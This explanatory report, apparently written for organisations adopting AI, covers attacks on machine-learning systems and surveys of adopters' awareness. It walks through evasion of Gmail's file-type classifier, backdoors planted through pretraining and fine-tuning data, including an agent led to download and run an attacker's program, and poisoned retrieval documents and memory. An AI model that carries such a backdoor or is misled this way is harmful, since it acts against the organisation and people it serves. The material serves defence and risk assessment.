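A classifier is a target if an outsider controls part of its input and gains from a wrong answer. *Evasion Attacks* lists content filtering, fraud detection and medical support among the uses where wrong predictions have practical consequences. A thief with a stolen card chooses the amount, the time and the shop, but not the card's history. Someone opening an account under a false identity supplies the photograph and the scan of the document. A user posting banned pictures can crop or recolour them until one gets past the filter. If a company's gate opens when a camera recognises a number plate, anyone who drives up controls part of what the camera sees. Outsiders have much less control over the input to a model that forecasts a factory's electricity use from the factory's own meters.

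Documented attacks on working systems are few. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found some cases of evasion and poisoning, but the practitioners seemed more worried about conventional security problems. Nasr and colleagues know of very few cases of a real attacker using the mathematical method described above. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier methods, such as changing the contrast of an image at random until the classifier makes a mistake. The rarity of the mathematical method does not protect an adopter much, because the easier methods also make its classifier fail.

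### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

Nasr and colleagues at Google studied a classifier that Gmail used to protect its customers. Gmail checks attachments in stages because its most thorough malware scanners are too slow to run on every file. A quick check first looks for known malware. Magika, the neural network they studied, then identifies the file's type with the help of some simpler tools, so that Gmail can send a PDF to the scanner that specialises in PDFs.

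The team attacked Magika instead of the scanners. Google had published the model, so an attacker could study an exact copy. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, the middle and the end. The team changed 13 bytes in each file without affecting how it worked, and Magika named the wrong type for 90% of the files, across seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

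The test favoured the attack because the team chose a malicious file that popular antivirus scanners had not detected. They had to remove the ".pdf" ending from the file name, because Gmail uses a crude, fixed rule that appears to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Altering the file's bytes could not get around this rule. Without the ending, a recipient's computer might not open the file, although a computer running Ubuntu Linux did.

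### What the defences cost

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on a digit classifier, it cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%, and on normal images from 0.94% to 0.84%.

Nasr and colleagues had a worse result with Magika. Adversarial training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. For a service that handles a million attachments a day, the drop to 97% would raise the number of files given the wrong type from 10,000 to 30,000. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time, and the team abandoned the approach.

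They also tried keeping the working model secret. When Google retrained Magika from a different random starting point, an attacker who used one substitute model and altered 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% with a copy of the real model. But training more substitutes raised the success rate again. Changing the model's design, or which parts of the file it reads, also made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

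Gmail adopted a different defence, which scrambles each file's bytes with one step of a standard encryption method and a secret key before the model reads them. Google trained the private model on scrambled files, so it still recognises the patterns, but an attacker without the key cannot build a close substitute. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

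This result only covers attackers who work through substitute models. Nasr and colleagues accept that someone who has the key, or can query the real system many times, could still get through. They aimed to stop the file-type model being the weakest part of Gmail's defences. An adopter that buys a classifier can ask the supplier whether it runs the model it has published, and what fixed rules surround that model. Limiting queries and hiding scores, which protect against model extraction, also help here.

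### How a backdoor works

Some attackers poison a model's data to make it worse in general. Halder and colleagues measured how a language model's overall quality falls as the share of corrupted text rises, and they used larger shares than studies of targeted attacks do. General damage also shows up in ordinary tests, so a developer has a chance to notice it.

A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the employer trains its own scoring model on past applications, and an attacker plants a few hundred old CVs that mention an invented professional society and carry top scores. The model learns to connect the society's name with a top score. Genuine CVs never mention the society, so tests on them give normal results. The attacker then adds the name to his own CV to get a top score.

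The genuine CVs don't correct the error because none of them mentions the society. The employer could add 10,000 more and still have no example of a bad candidate who belonged to it. The share of poisoned data in the whole dataset can therefore be a poor measure of the danger.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, often 0.1%. This assumption made larger models seem harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested it for Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

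The researchers studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from huge quantities of text, mostly from the web. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a few hundred random word fragments. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger, and normal text otherwise.

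The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The same pattern appeared in a second test, which made an existing model switch from English to German when it met a trigger. It also held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. With Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

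The study did not show that 250 documents can make a commercial chatbot steal data. The main backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure, and Anthropic itself limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model was much smaller than today's leading models. The figure of 250 is not an exact threshold, because the team tested nothing between 100 and 250. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

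### What later research found

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether planted text would reach a model's training data by simulating an attacker who posts comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl had comments. When the team replaced these with planted comments, 71.9% survived the extraction of the page's text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying the three figures gives an inclusion rate of about 0.13% of the crawled pages.

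At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. The rewriting removed gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Readable false claims may therefore be more practical for an attacker than strange triggers.

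Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour across the whole training process. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of three small models, then trained them on only clean data to become agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

The backdoor survived in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. When the trigger was a type of folder name that could occur naturally on the target's computer, the agent ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so for 10.5%. The agent never ran the command on an ordinary test set without the trigger, and it did about as well as a clean model on general benchmarks, so an adopter that tested it on normal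 tasks would have found nothing wrong.

The strong results required far more than 250 documents. In the study, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker who relied on comments would have to try nearly 400 million pages to plant that many. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the rare-string backdoor worked for only 1.4% of requests. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger at such low rates.

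Attackers might find it easier to plant data by other routes. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training set. In a newer version of that set, though, all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents.

Results differ on the effect of model size. In Hu and colleagues' tests, success with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its competitor, and their larger models kept less of it after instruction training than their smaller ones did. The results may differ because the planted behaviours were different. Ordinary training on helpful answers could dilute a general preference but rarely affect a rule that applies only when a trigger is present. Nobody has settled this, and all of these models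 were much smaller than leading commercial ones.

### Fine-tuning data and feedback loops

Few adopters pretrain a model, but many could fine-tune one with examples from their own records or outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, though researchers have studied this route less.

Adding clean examples is not a reliable remedy for planted data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) planted a persona in two small models so that it appeared when a particular name came up. The persona appeared at most 8.3% of the time with up to 1,000 clean examples in the fine-tuning data, but with 20,000 it appeared 71.9% of the time in one model and 77.3% in the other. It almost never appeared when the clean examples were general instructions and answers, so a developer would have to test how a particular mixture behaves.

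Some systems keep learning from their users. A mail filter may retrain every week on messages that people have marked "spam" or "not spam", so a spammer with enough accounts can influence what it learns. Suppose the training data contains 100 messages with a certain phrase, and 60 of them are marked as spam. If the spammer's accounts mark another 200 messages with that phrase as "not spam", the phrase's spam share falls from 60% to 20%. In a dataset of a million messages, those 200 reports are 0.02% of the total, and overall accuracy would hardly change. The operator can limit the damage by giving less weight to new accounts, and by comparing each retrained model with the previous one on a fixed set of messages that users can't influence.

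Malware classifiers need regular updates because malware changes. Operators may add a second model, called a drift detector, to warn them when new files no longer resemble the old ones. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on the classifier work differently against the drift detector. Operators therefore can't learn from testing the classifier alone how the two will behave together.

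### Documents and memory

An attacker can poison an organisation's data even if the organisation doesn't train its own models. If its AI system answers questions from company files, a false document planted in those files can lead to false answers, and the attacker needs no access to the model. Unlike the attacks described earlier, this one relies on false information rather than hidden instructions.

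The planted document must resemble the expected question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and then persuade the model to give the wrong answer. *TRIS* (2026) reports that in earlier research, five planted texts per question were enough to succeed more than 90% of the time. If a system fetches five documents for each question and the attacker's five rank highest, the model does not receive the correct information.

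A single planted document may be enough to make a model wrong. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that disguises one document as an update, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model the target uses. In a company, such a document might claim that a supplier has changed its bank details or that a safety limit has a new value. The disguise is effective because it makes sense for language models, and for most employees, to favour newer information.

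Filters that judge a document only by its text are weak against planted documents. *RAGSentinel* (2026) explains that the attacker writes the planted text to be relevant, fluent and plausible, so the filter examines what the attacker controls. Better evidence comes from outside the text, such as who added the document, when, and whether other sources agree. Agreement helps only if the sources are independent, because one person can plant several documents that support each other.

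Some assistants also keep a memory of earlier conversations. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists memory as one place where planted content can persist across sessions. The recruitment assistant might save a note that a university has closed, based on a claim in one applicant's CV, and use it against other applicants for months. Deleting the CV would not delete the note. An adopter should find out whether its assistant has a memory, what can write to it, and how to inspect and clear it.

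### Downloaded models

A downloaded model can harm an organisation in two ways. The file may contain code that runs as soon as someone opens it, which gives the attacker access to the computer. The model itself may also contain a backdoor, which corrupts its answers but does not affect the computer.

Harmful code is the better-documented danger. A file in Pickle, a common format for storing models, can run commands when a program loads it. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that people have found many malicious repositories exploiting this format on Hugging Face, a large public library of models. Hugging Face scans uploads, but its scanner relies on lists of permitted and forbidden patterns, which are never complete.

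*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the scanners with harmful files. One scanner gave different verdicts on the same malicious file depending on how its name ended. Another detected a standard malicious pickle file but labelled two harmful files in a less common format "not a model". If Hugging Face shows no warning, the scanner may just not have recognised the file's format.

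A file format that stores only numbers prevents code from running when the file loads, but a backdoor would remain because it consists of those numbers. Routine changes by a later owner may not remove it either. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, which summarises a 2026 report by the network company Cisco, says that developers often convert, compress, merge and fine-tune models, and that subtle tampering can persist through these changes. It also says that many repositories offer little cryptographic proof of where a model came from or who has modified it.

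### What provenance checks catch and miss

Provenance is the record of where a file or document came from and who has changed it. The table shows the limits of the common checks.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature on a model file | Changes made after the publisher signed it | Poison that was there before the signature; a dishonest publisher |
| Scan of a model file for harmful code | Known patterns in formats the scanner supports | Unfamiliar formats; backdoors in the model's numbers |
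| The provider's list of training sources | Datasets with a bad reputation or no clear origin | A few hundred planted pages in a large web crawl |
| Record of who added each retrieved document | Files from strangers or unexpected accounts | Lies from a trusted or stolen account; false claims that an employee copied in good faith |
| Log of what wrote each memory entry | Entries that came from outside content | False statements by authorised users |

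A signature proves that a file is the one the publisher released, so it rules out a copy that someone altered on the way. It does not protect against a problem already in the file when the publisher released it. If the publisher later announces such a problem, signatures help an adopter that records its model versions identify which systems to check.

Checks on training data offer less protection to a company that rents a model, because even the provider can't read all of the data. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent does. Whatever its trigger, a backdoored agent must run a particular command to do harm, so the limits used against prompt injection, such as narrow permissions and human approval, help here too. They would not stop a model that only gives a wrong answer, such as an inflated score for a CV that mentions a particular society. To catch that, an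 employer needs a recruiter to read some CVs before seeing their scores.

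## What do surveys show about how many adopters know the risks and act on them?

Many cyber security surveys question only larger organisations that employ specialists, although most businesses have fewer than ten staff. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), part of an annual series from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), also covers small businesses. For the latest edition, the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 randomly chosen businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to match UK businesses by size, sector and region. The survey excludes sole traders and all of the public sector except education.

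This edition was the first with questions on AI. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Ipsos asked all three groups whether they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI. Of these businesses, 24% had them, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to do so. Charities gave similar answers.

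About 7.4% of UK businesses with employees (31% × 24%), or roughly 105,000 of 1.4 million, are engaged with AI and have security practices for it. Just under 10% are engaged with AI and have no plans for such practices.

The 24% includes businesses that are only considering AI, so the share of actual users who have taken precautions may be different. Businesses with AI security practices make up 7.4% of the total, and businesses that already use AI make up 21%. If every business with practices were already a user, about 35% of users would have them, so that is the upper limit. The true share is probably lower, because some businesses will have drawn up rules before adopting AI.

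DSIT gives a margin of error of up to 2.6 percentage points for questions put to every business. Fewer businesses answered the question on AI security, so its margin is wider, at roughly four points by a similar calculation. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 28%.

### What a "yes" can mean

It is harder to know what businesses had in mind when they said they had practices for AI, because the risks include staff pasting customer records into a chatbot and wrong answers that nobody checks, as well as attacks. A business that had only told its staff not to enter personal data could truthfully say yes, but that rule would not protect it against an instruction hidden in a CV. Another business might say no even though its recruitment assistant cannot send email without approval, because it thinks of this useful safeguard as an ordinary setting.

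Some respondents will also have given the more flattering answer. DSIT lists this among the survey's limitations, along with the possibility that organisations that have had serious incidents are less willing to take part.

The follow-up interviews show that people can use the terms loosely. One charity told DSIT that it used "closed-source AI" so that its data stayed inside the organisation. Closed source means that the provider doesn't publish the model, which doesn't determine where the data goes. An open model on the charity's own servers would do more to keep the data inside the organisation. The charity may have meant a business product whose contract protects its data, which would be a sensible choice. A survey interviewer who recorded only a yes would not learn whether it did.

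Almost half of businesses (45%) said AI was not relevant to them. Some of these will have a spam filter or fraud check that runs on machine learning, or staff who use a chatbot without telling anyone, which is known as shadow AI. The 21% is therefore the share of businesses that know they use AI. Businesses that use AI without knowing it are unlikely to have done anything to protect it.

### The pattern by size

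Larger businesses are more likely to use AI. According to DSIT, 39% of medium-sized businesses and 45% of large ones had adopted some AI tools, compared with 21% of businesses overall. The main report does not break down AI security practices by size. A breakdown for large businesses would be imprecise, because the sample had only 155 of them, and a 45% adoption rate implies that about 70 used AI.

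Other security measures in the survey vary strongly with business size. In the table, micro businesses have 1 to 9 employees, small ones 10 to 49, medium ones 50 to 249 and large ones 250 or more.

| Measure | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal policy covering cyber security risks | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Staff training or awareness session in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
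| Formal review of risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

Security practices for AI probably follow the same pattern, although the gap may be narrower. The AI question went only to businesses that use or are considering AI, and micro businesses in that group may be more interested in technology than most micro businesses.

Who answers the survey also varies with the size of the business. Ipsos asked for whoever had most responsibility for cyber security. In micro businesses this was usually the chief executive, the owner or another senior manager, and it was someone in an IT role in only 3%. In small businesses it was most often the office manager. These people know the business well but may not know what the software does. Even on the simpler question of whether they had insurance against cyber attacks, 22% of business respondents didn't know the answer.

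### What leaders of larger organisations report

International surveys of senior people give much higher figures. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The chart behind this figure is titled "Perception of increase or decrease in cyber risks over the past year", which suggests that respondents rated each risk separately. If so, 87% said that this risk had grown, whether or not they thought it had grown the fastest, and the Forum called it the fastest-growing because more respondents said this of it than of any other risk.

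On either reading, the figure measures respondents' impressions of a trend. They didn't have to name a vulnerability or say whether their own organisation had one.

The share of organisations with a process to assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in the Forum's 2025 survey to 64% in its 2026 survey. In the later survey, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them once, and about a third had no process. Periodic review matters because AI products change after purchase. If an employer assessed its recruitment assistant before the supplier gave it access to the mailbox, the assessment missed the most dangerous permission.

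The Forum takes the rise as a sign that more organisations are managing AI in a structured way. That may be true, but unless the same organisations answered both times, some of the rise could come from a change in who took part.

The most recent figures come from the professional services firm PwC, which surveyed 3,934 leaders in 71 countries from May to July 2026. Half of those in charge of security or technology put attacks on AI systems among their top five preparedness gaps, more than chose any other threat (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). This is good evidence that many security executives have heard of such attacks and feel unprepared for them.

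The ranking is weaker evidence of how unprepared companies are, because it only compares threats with each other. Even a company with excellent defences has five areas where it is weakest, and a company with poor defences everywhere might leave attacks on AI out of its top five because it has more urgent gaps. Executives also have a reason to mention gaps, since they are asking for money to close them. Still, admitting to a gap is less flattering than claiming to have a process, so the wish to look good probably distorts this answer less.

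### Why the figures differ

The surveys seem to disagree about how many organisations act, but they asked different people about different things.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure shows | Percentage of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Person most responsible for cyber security in a UK business | 24% have security practices for AI | Businesses that use, are adopting or are considering AI |
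| World Economic Forum | Leaders, including chief executives and heads of security | 64% have a process to assess AI tools | Organisations in the survey |
| PwC, as reported by Markovic | Security and technology executives in 71 countries | 50% put attacks on AI in their top five preparedness gaps | These executives |

Organisation size is probably the biggest reason for the gap between 24% and 64%. Micro businesses make up 81% of UK businesses with employees and small ones another 16%, so they largely determine any weighted UK average. The World Economic Forum calls an organisation small if it has 1,000 employees or fewer, which would include many businesses that count as large in the UK survey. The Forum's largest size category is for organisations with more than 100,000 employees.

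The UK figures show how much results can vary with size within a single survey. In the past year, 19% of all businesses had trained staff in cyber security, compared with 84% of large ones. That 65-point gap is wider than the 40-point gap between the two AI figures, so both AI figures could be correct for the organisations they describe. An adopter that wants to compare itself with others should use the survey of organisations its own size. A firm of 12 people, for example, shouldn't conclude from the 64% figure that most of its competitors have a process.

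The choice of base explains less of the gap. Leaving out businesses that are only considering AI could raise the UK figure to 35% at most, still far below the Forum's 64%. Wording doesn't obviously explain the rest. The Forum asked about assessing tools, which seems narrower than the UK question about any practice or process, so it should have received fewer positive answers.

Question wording affects what surveys can show about attacks on AI. In the PwC survey, more than half of the leaders asked about "AI-enabled attacks" put the same three in their top five: botnets that AI directs at scale, which are attacks with AI, and adversarial attacks and data poisoning, which are attacks on AI. A leader worried about AI-written phishing and one worried about a poisoned fraud model could therefore give similar answers about "AI threats" but need different defences.

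The Forum's figures on generative AI have a similar problem. Data leaks were the leading concern for 34% of respondents, up from 22% a year earlier, while concern about attackers' growing capabilities fell from 47% to 29%. An attacker can cause a data leak with an injected instruction, but an employee can also cause one by pasting a contract into a public chatbot, so the increase shows more concern about AI that organisations use themselves, but not necessarily about attacks on it.

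Answers also depend on whether the interviewer offers a list. When DSIT asked businesses where they had looked for advice, only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre. When interviewers read out the names of government schemes and campaigns, 17% recognised Cyber Essentials and 30% recognised Cyber Aware. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that if a survey lists "data poisoning", some of the people who choose it will not have heard of it before.

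### Did one in four organisations suffer data poisoning?

The compliance company IO, formerly ISMS.online, surveyed 3,001 cyber and information security managers in the UK and US. Sims's *One-in-four organisations falling victim to AI data poisoning* reports the widely repeated finding that 26% of their organisations had fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year. The article describes poisoning only of training data, not of documents that a system retrieves.

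A random sample of 3,001 people would have a sampling error of less than two percentage points. But a large sample doesn't correct the errors that arise when respondents misunderstand a question or can't answer it. Neither Sims nor TechInformed, which interviewed two of IO's executives about the survey, gives the wording of the question or says how IO recruited respondents. Neither describes a real case, though IO's chief product officer, Sam Peters, gives examples of what might happen, such as an AI system approving transactions that it should have flagged.

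To know that someone had poisoned its data, an organisation would have to notice that a model was behaving wrongly, trace the problem to particular data and establish that someone had planted it. Each step is hard because backdoors pass ordinary tests, a company that rents its model can't see the training data, and bad data often gets into systems by accident. Detection is easier when the poison is a false document in the organisation's own files, or when a group of suspicious accounts has marked spam as "not spam". But it is still hard to believe that a quarter of organisations investigated such a case within a year and confirmed an attack.

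IO's figure looks even less likely when compared with figures for ordinary attacks. In DSIT's UK survey, 23% of large businesses and 7% of all businesses had identified malware aimed at their devices. Most businesses run dedicated malware-detection software. If IO's figure were right, organisations would be finding data poisoning, which few have any tool to detect, more often than large UK businesses find malware.

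The 26% figure is also high given how many organisations use AI. Among the UK's large businesses, 45% have adopted AI tools. If IO's respondents had adopted AI at the same rate, more than half of the adopters would have been poisoned and noticed it. The share is probably smaller, because 54% of respondents said they had deployed AI too quickly, which suggests that more of them use it. But even if every organisation in the sample used AI, a quarter would have had to detect an attack that leaves very little trace.

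Some respondents may have counted failed attempts, incidents at a supplier, or poor data with no attacker behind it as data poisoning. Technical terms can confuse people. When DSIT tested its own questionnaire, respondents struggled with "pseudonymisation" and Ipsos removed it. IO questioned security managers, who know more of the vocabulary, but they could still take "data poisoning" to mean any harmful data.

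Other changes in IO's results are so large that they suggest a change in the questions or the sample. Sims reports that the share of organisations using "AI, machine learning or blockchain" for security, a question that combines AI with an unrelated technology, rose from 27% in 2024 to 79%. IO's chief executive told TechInformed that the share requiring suppliers to comply with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, rose from 1% to 28% in a year. Fast changes do happen, as the share of large UK businesses that require suppliers to hold any security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year. But only 11% of UK businesses of all sizes have such a requirement.

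IO also has an interest in the result. It sells a compliance platform, and its chief executive responded to the findings by recommending ISO 42001. The number may still be right and the advice good, but such a company gains from an alarming headline and would have less reason than a university or a statistics office to check whether respondents understood the question.

The actual rate of data poisoning could be higher or lower than 26%, because organisations miss real attacks and also report attacks that didn't happen. The survey gives no way to tell which error is larger, so the figure is a poor basis for estimating an adopter's own risk or justifying a budget.

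### What happened when researchers asked for details

The 2022 survey of machine-learning practitioners by Grosse and colleagues shows how much a yes-or-no question can overstate the frequency of incidents. Its rates are of historical interest, because it predates the spread of language models through ordinary businesses and its list of attacks doesn't include prompt injection. Its method is still useful, because the researchers asked people who reported an incident to describe the worst one.

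Of the 139 participants, 24 (17.3%) answered yes when asked whether someone or something had got around their AI systems, but only five, or 3.6% of all participants, described an incident that matched an attack on machine learning. Of the other descriptions, nine were too vague to classify, six were of data breaches that probably had nothing to do with AI, and four were of conventional attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

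None of the five cases clearly describes a skilled outside hacker, although most organisations would picture one if asked about data poisoning. Two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One concerned job seekers who gamed a recruitment system, which resembles the hidden skill lists in CVs. The last two were poisoning. One was described vaguely. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt that automation threatened their jobs, and they stalled or sabotaged the work.

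The researchers could also have missed cases. Participants described only their worst incident, and 17 of the 24 had experienced more than one. About a quarter of the participants were academics with no industry experience, who had less opportunity to see attacks on working systems. But the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online groups, including one for a toolkit that defends models against attacks, and people in such groups are more likely than most to recognise an attack.

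Grosse and colleagues also included a fake attack in the questionnaire, in which someone alters training data to delete a model that nobody has trained yet. Participants rated it much less relevant than the real attacks, so most were reading carefully, but some still reported high concern about an attack that can't happen. Any survey that asks about a list of threats will record some concern of this kind, and few include a fake threat to measure it.

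The written answers show that low concern can be well informed. Among participants who thought poisoning was irrelevant to their work, the most common reason was that outsiders could not reach their data. One explained that the training data came from clinical studies the organisation ran itself. These participants had considered how an attacker might reach the data and decided it was not possible. They may have been wrong, as the sabotaged labels show, but a survey that counts only "concerned" and "unconcerned" would group them with people who had never heard of poisoning.

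Participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning reported an average of 3.45 out of seven safeguards, compared with 2.72 for the others. The paper gives two different significance levels for this gap, 0.0024 in the text and 0.05 in the appendix, so the evidence for it may be weaker than the lower figure suggests. The gap also doesn't show that knowledge led to the safeguards, because people whose employers take security seriously may learn more about attacks as a result.

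### Recognition, location and action

Security executives and specialists now commonly recognise the risks. The PwC result is the clearest evidence because it specifically concerns attacks on AI systems. The UK survey has no comparable figure for small-business owners. DSIT reports that the organisations interviewed mostly raised control over their data and the possibility that AI would make phishing emails more convincing. Such phishing uses AI but doesn't target AI systems, so an owner who worries about "AI attacks" may still not know that an outsider's document could mislead the business's own AI assistant.

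None of these surveys asked organisations where an attack could enter their own systems. The closest measures cover what an organisation would need to know to answer that question. In the UK, 29% of businesses (70% of large ones) keep a list of their critical assets, and only 15% formally review the risks from their immediate suppliers. Markovic reports that only about half of the companies in PwC's survey had classified their data by sensitivity. An organisation that doesn't know which of its files are sensitive can't tell what an attacker would gain by misleading an AI assistant with access to them.

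A better survey could ask respondents to pick one AI system they use and say which outsiders can put text, images or files into it, and what it can do without a person's approval. A recruiter or office manager could answer without knowing any technical terms, and "don't know" would be an informative answer.

Surveys show more about whether adopters act on the risks than whether they know about them, but mostly they show only that some measure exists. The UK incident survey can't show whether the measures work, partly because it has no category for attacks on AI. If a hidden instruction in a CV made an AI assistant send out applicants' details, the employer might report this as unauthorised access by an outsider, put it under "other", or never find out.

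In the UK, 38% of AI-engaged businesses planned to introduce practices within a year. If all of them did so, the share with practices would rise from 24% to 62%, but past behaviour suggests that many won't. Of the businesses that recalled government guidance on cyber security, 38% had changed something because of it and 46% had done nothing, according to DSIT. Progress can also reverse, as it did when the share of small businesses that carried out a cyber security risk assessment rose from 41% to 48% in one year and fell back to 41% in the next. If the next edition of the survey repeats the AI question, it will show how many of the plans became practices.

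## How well do the people who build and run AI systems understand the attacks?

Developers and security staff choose models, set permissions and investigate incidents, so their understanding of the attacks matters to an organisation that adopts AI. Since 2020, six studies have questioned them in more depth than a survey that counts how many people choose "data poisoning" from a list. Most of these studies used interviews, in which researchers can ask what participants mean by the term. Each study covers between 12 and 35 people or organisations, and most participants volunteered, so the counts can't be used to estimate rates for the whole profession.

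### Early studies of machine-learning teams

The oldest study predates the spread of chatbots and is now mainly of historical interest. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), who all worked at Microsoft, asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine-learning systems. At each one, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, and 22 were in fields where security was already a priority, such as finance, health care and government.

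All 28 organisations said that the security of AI mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, three said they secured their machine-learning systems. One analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

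Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and six said theft of a model. Only two chose adversarial inputs, the subject of most academic research. Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning was a popular answer partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon posting abuse. One financial technology company mentioned Tay when describing its fear that its own system might recommend something inappropriate to customers. The answers may therefore have been influenced as much by a famous incident as by the organisations' own exposure.

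No organisation chose an attack on the supply chain, such as a tampered model. Each could pick only one attack, so some may still have worried about it. But many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular free libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, were already secure against manipulation. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a cloud service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms".

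Kumar and colleagues thought this assumption came from experience with ordinary software, which large publishers test before release. It applies less well to machine learning, because a library can be free of programming errors and still produce a model that misclassifies altered inputs.

In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) studied how people picture the attacks. They interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees and gave them drawing tasks. Participants described a machine-learning project, then the steps from its data to its output, then the possible threats. Near the end, the interviewers presented example attacks and asked how each might work in the participant's own system. The paper dates the interviews to 2019, but the researchers write that they had to hold them online because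 of the pandemic, so the interviews must have taken place later.

The participants understood machine learning well, and nine of the 14 who returned a questionnaire had doctorates, but few of the attacks were well known to them. They also often mixed attacks on machine learning with other security problems, and might mention altered inputs and cryptographic keys in the same sentence. This confusion could lead to the wrong defence. Encryption, for example, stops outsiders from reading or changing a stored file, but it doesn't prevent an attack through a CV that the employer invited a stranger to send.

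The participants described whole workflows, often with several models in them, while academic researchers mostly studied a single model in isolation. This gave the participants an advantage, because their view was closer to how an attacker would approach a company. In the Gmail test, for example, a malicious file got through by fooling the model that sorted files for the scanners. But Bieringer and colleagues judged that most participants didn't understand the attacks well enough to secure a system in use, and more than a third felt unsure about the subject.

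### Does a security background make people more concerned?

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared professionals with students in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. The industry part was a ten-minute online survey of 12 people who worked in security or machine learning. The paper appeared in February 2026, but the researchers recruited some of these people at a conference in March 2023. Many participants had studied at Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work.

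The researchers tested five hypotheses. One concerned "capture the flag" platforms, websites where people practise hacking by solving puzzles.

| Hypothesis | The researchers' verdict | What the 12 answers show |
|---|---|---|
| A background in security, machine learning or privacy influences concern about the attacks | Held for security, and for education in privacy; failed for machine learning | No reliable link with any background |
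| Professionals learn about the attacks on capture-the-flag platforms | No support | Nobody mentioned them; social media was the most popular source |
| Current security policies follow proper hygiene for these attacks | No support | Five of the 12 had met a security problem in a machine-learning project |
| Non-technical factors such as ethics and money matter when companies adopt safeguards | Consistent with the answers | Participants rated ethics highest and money lowest |
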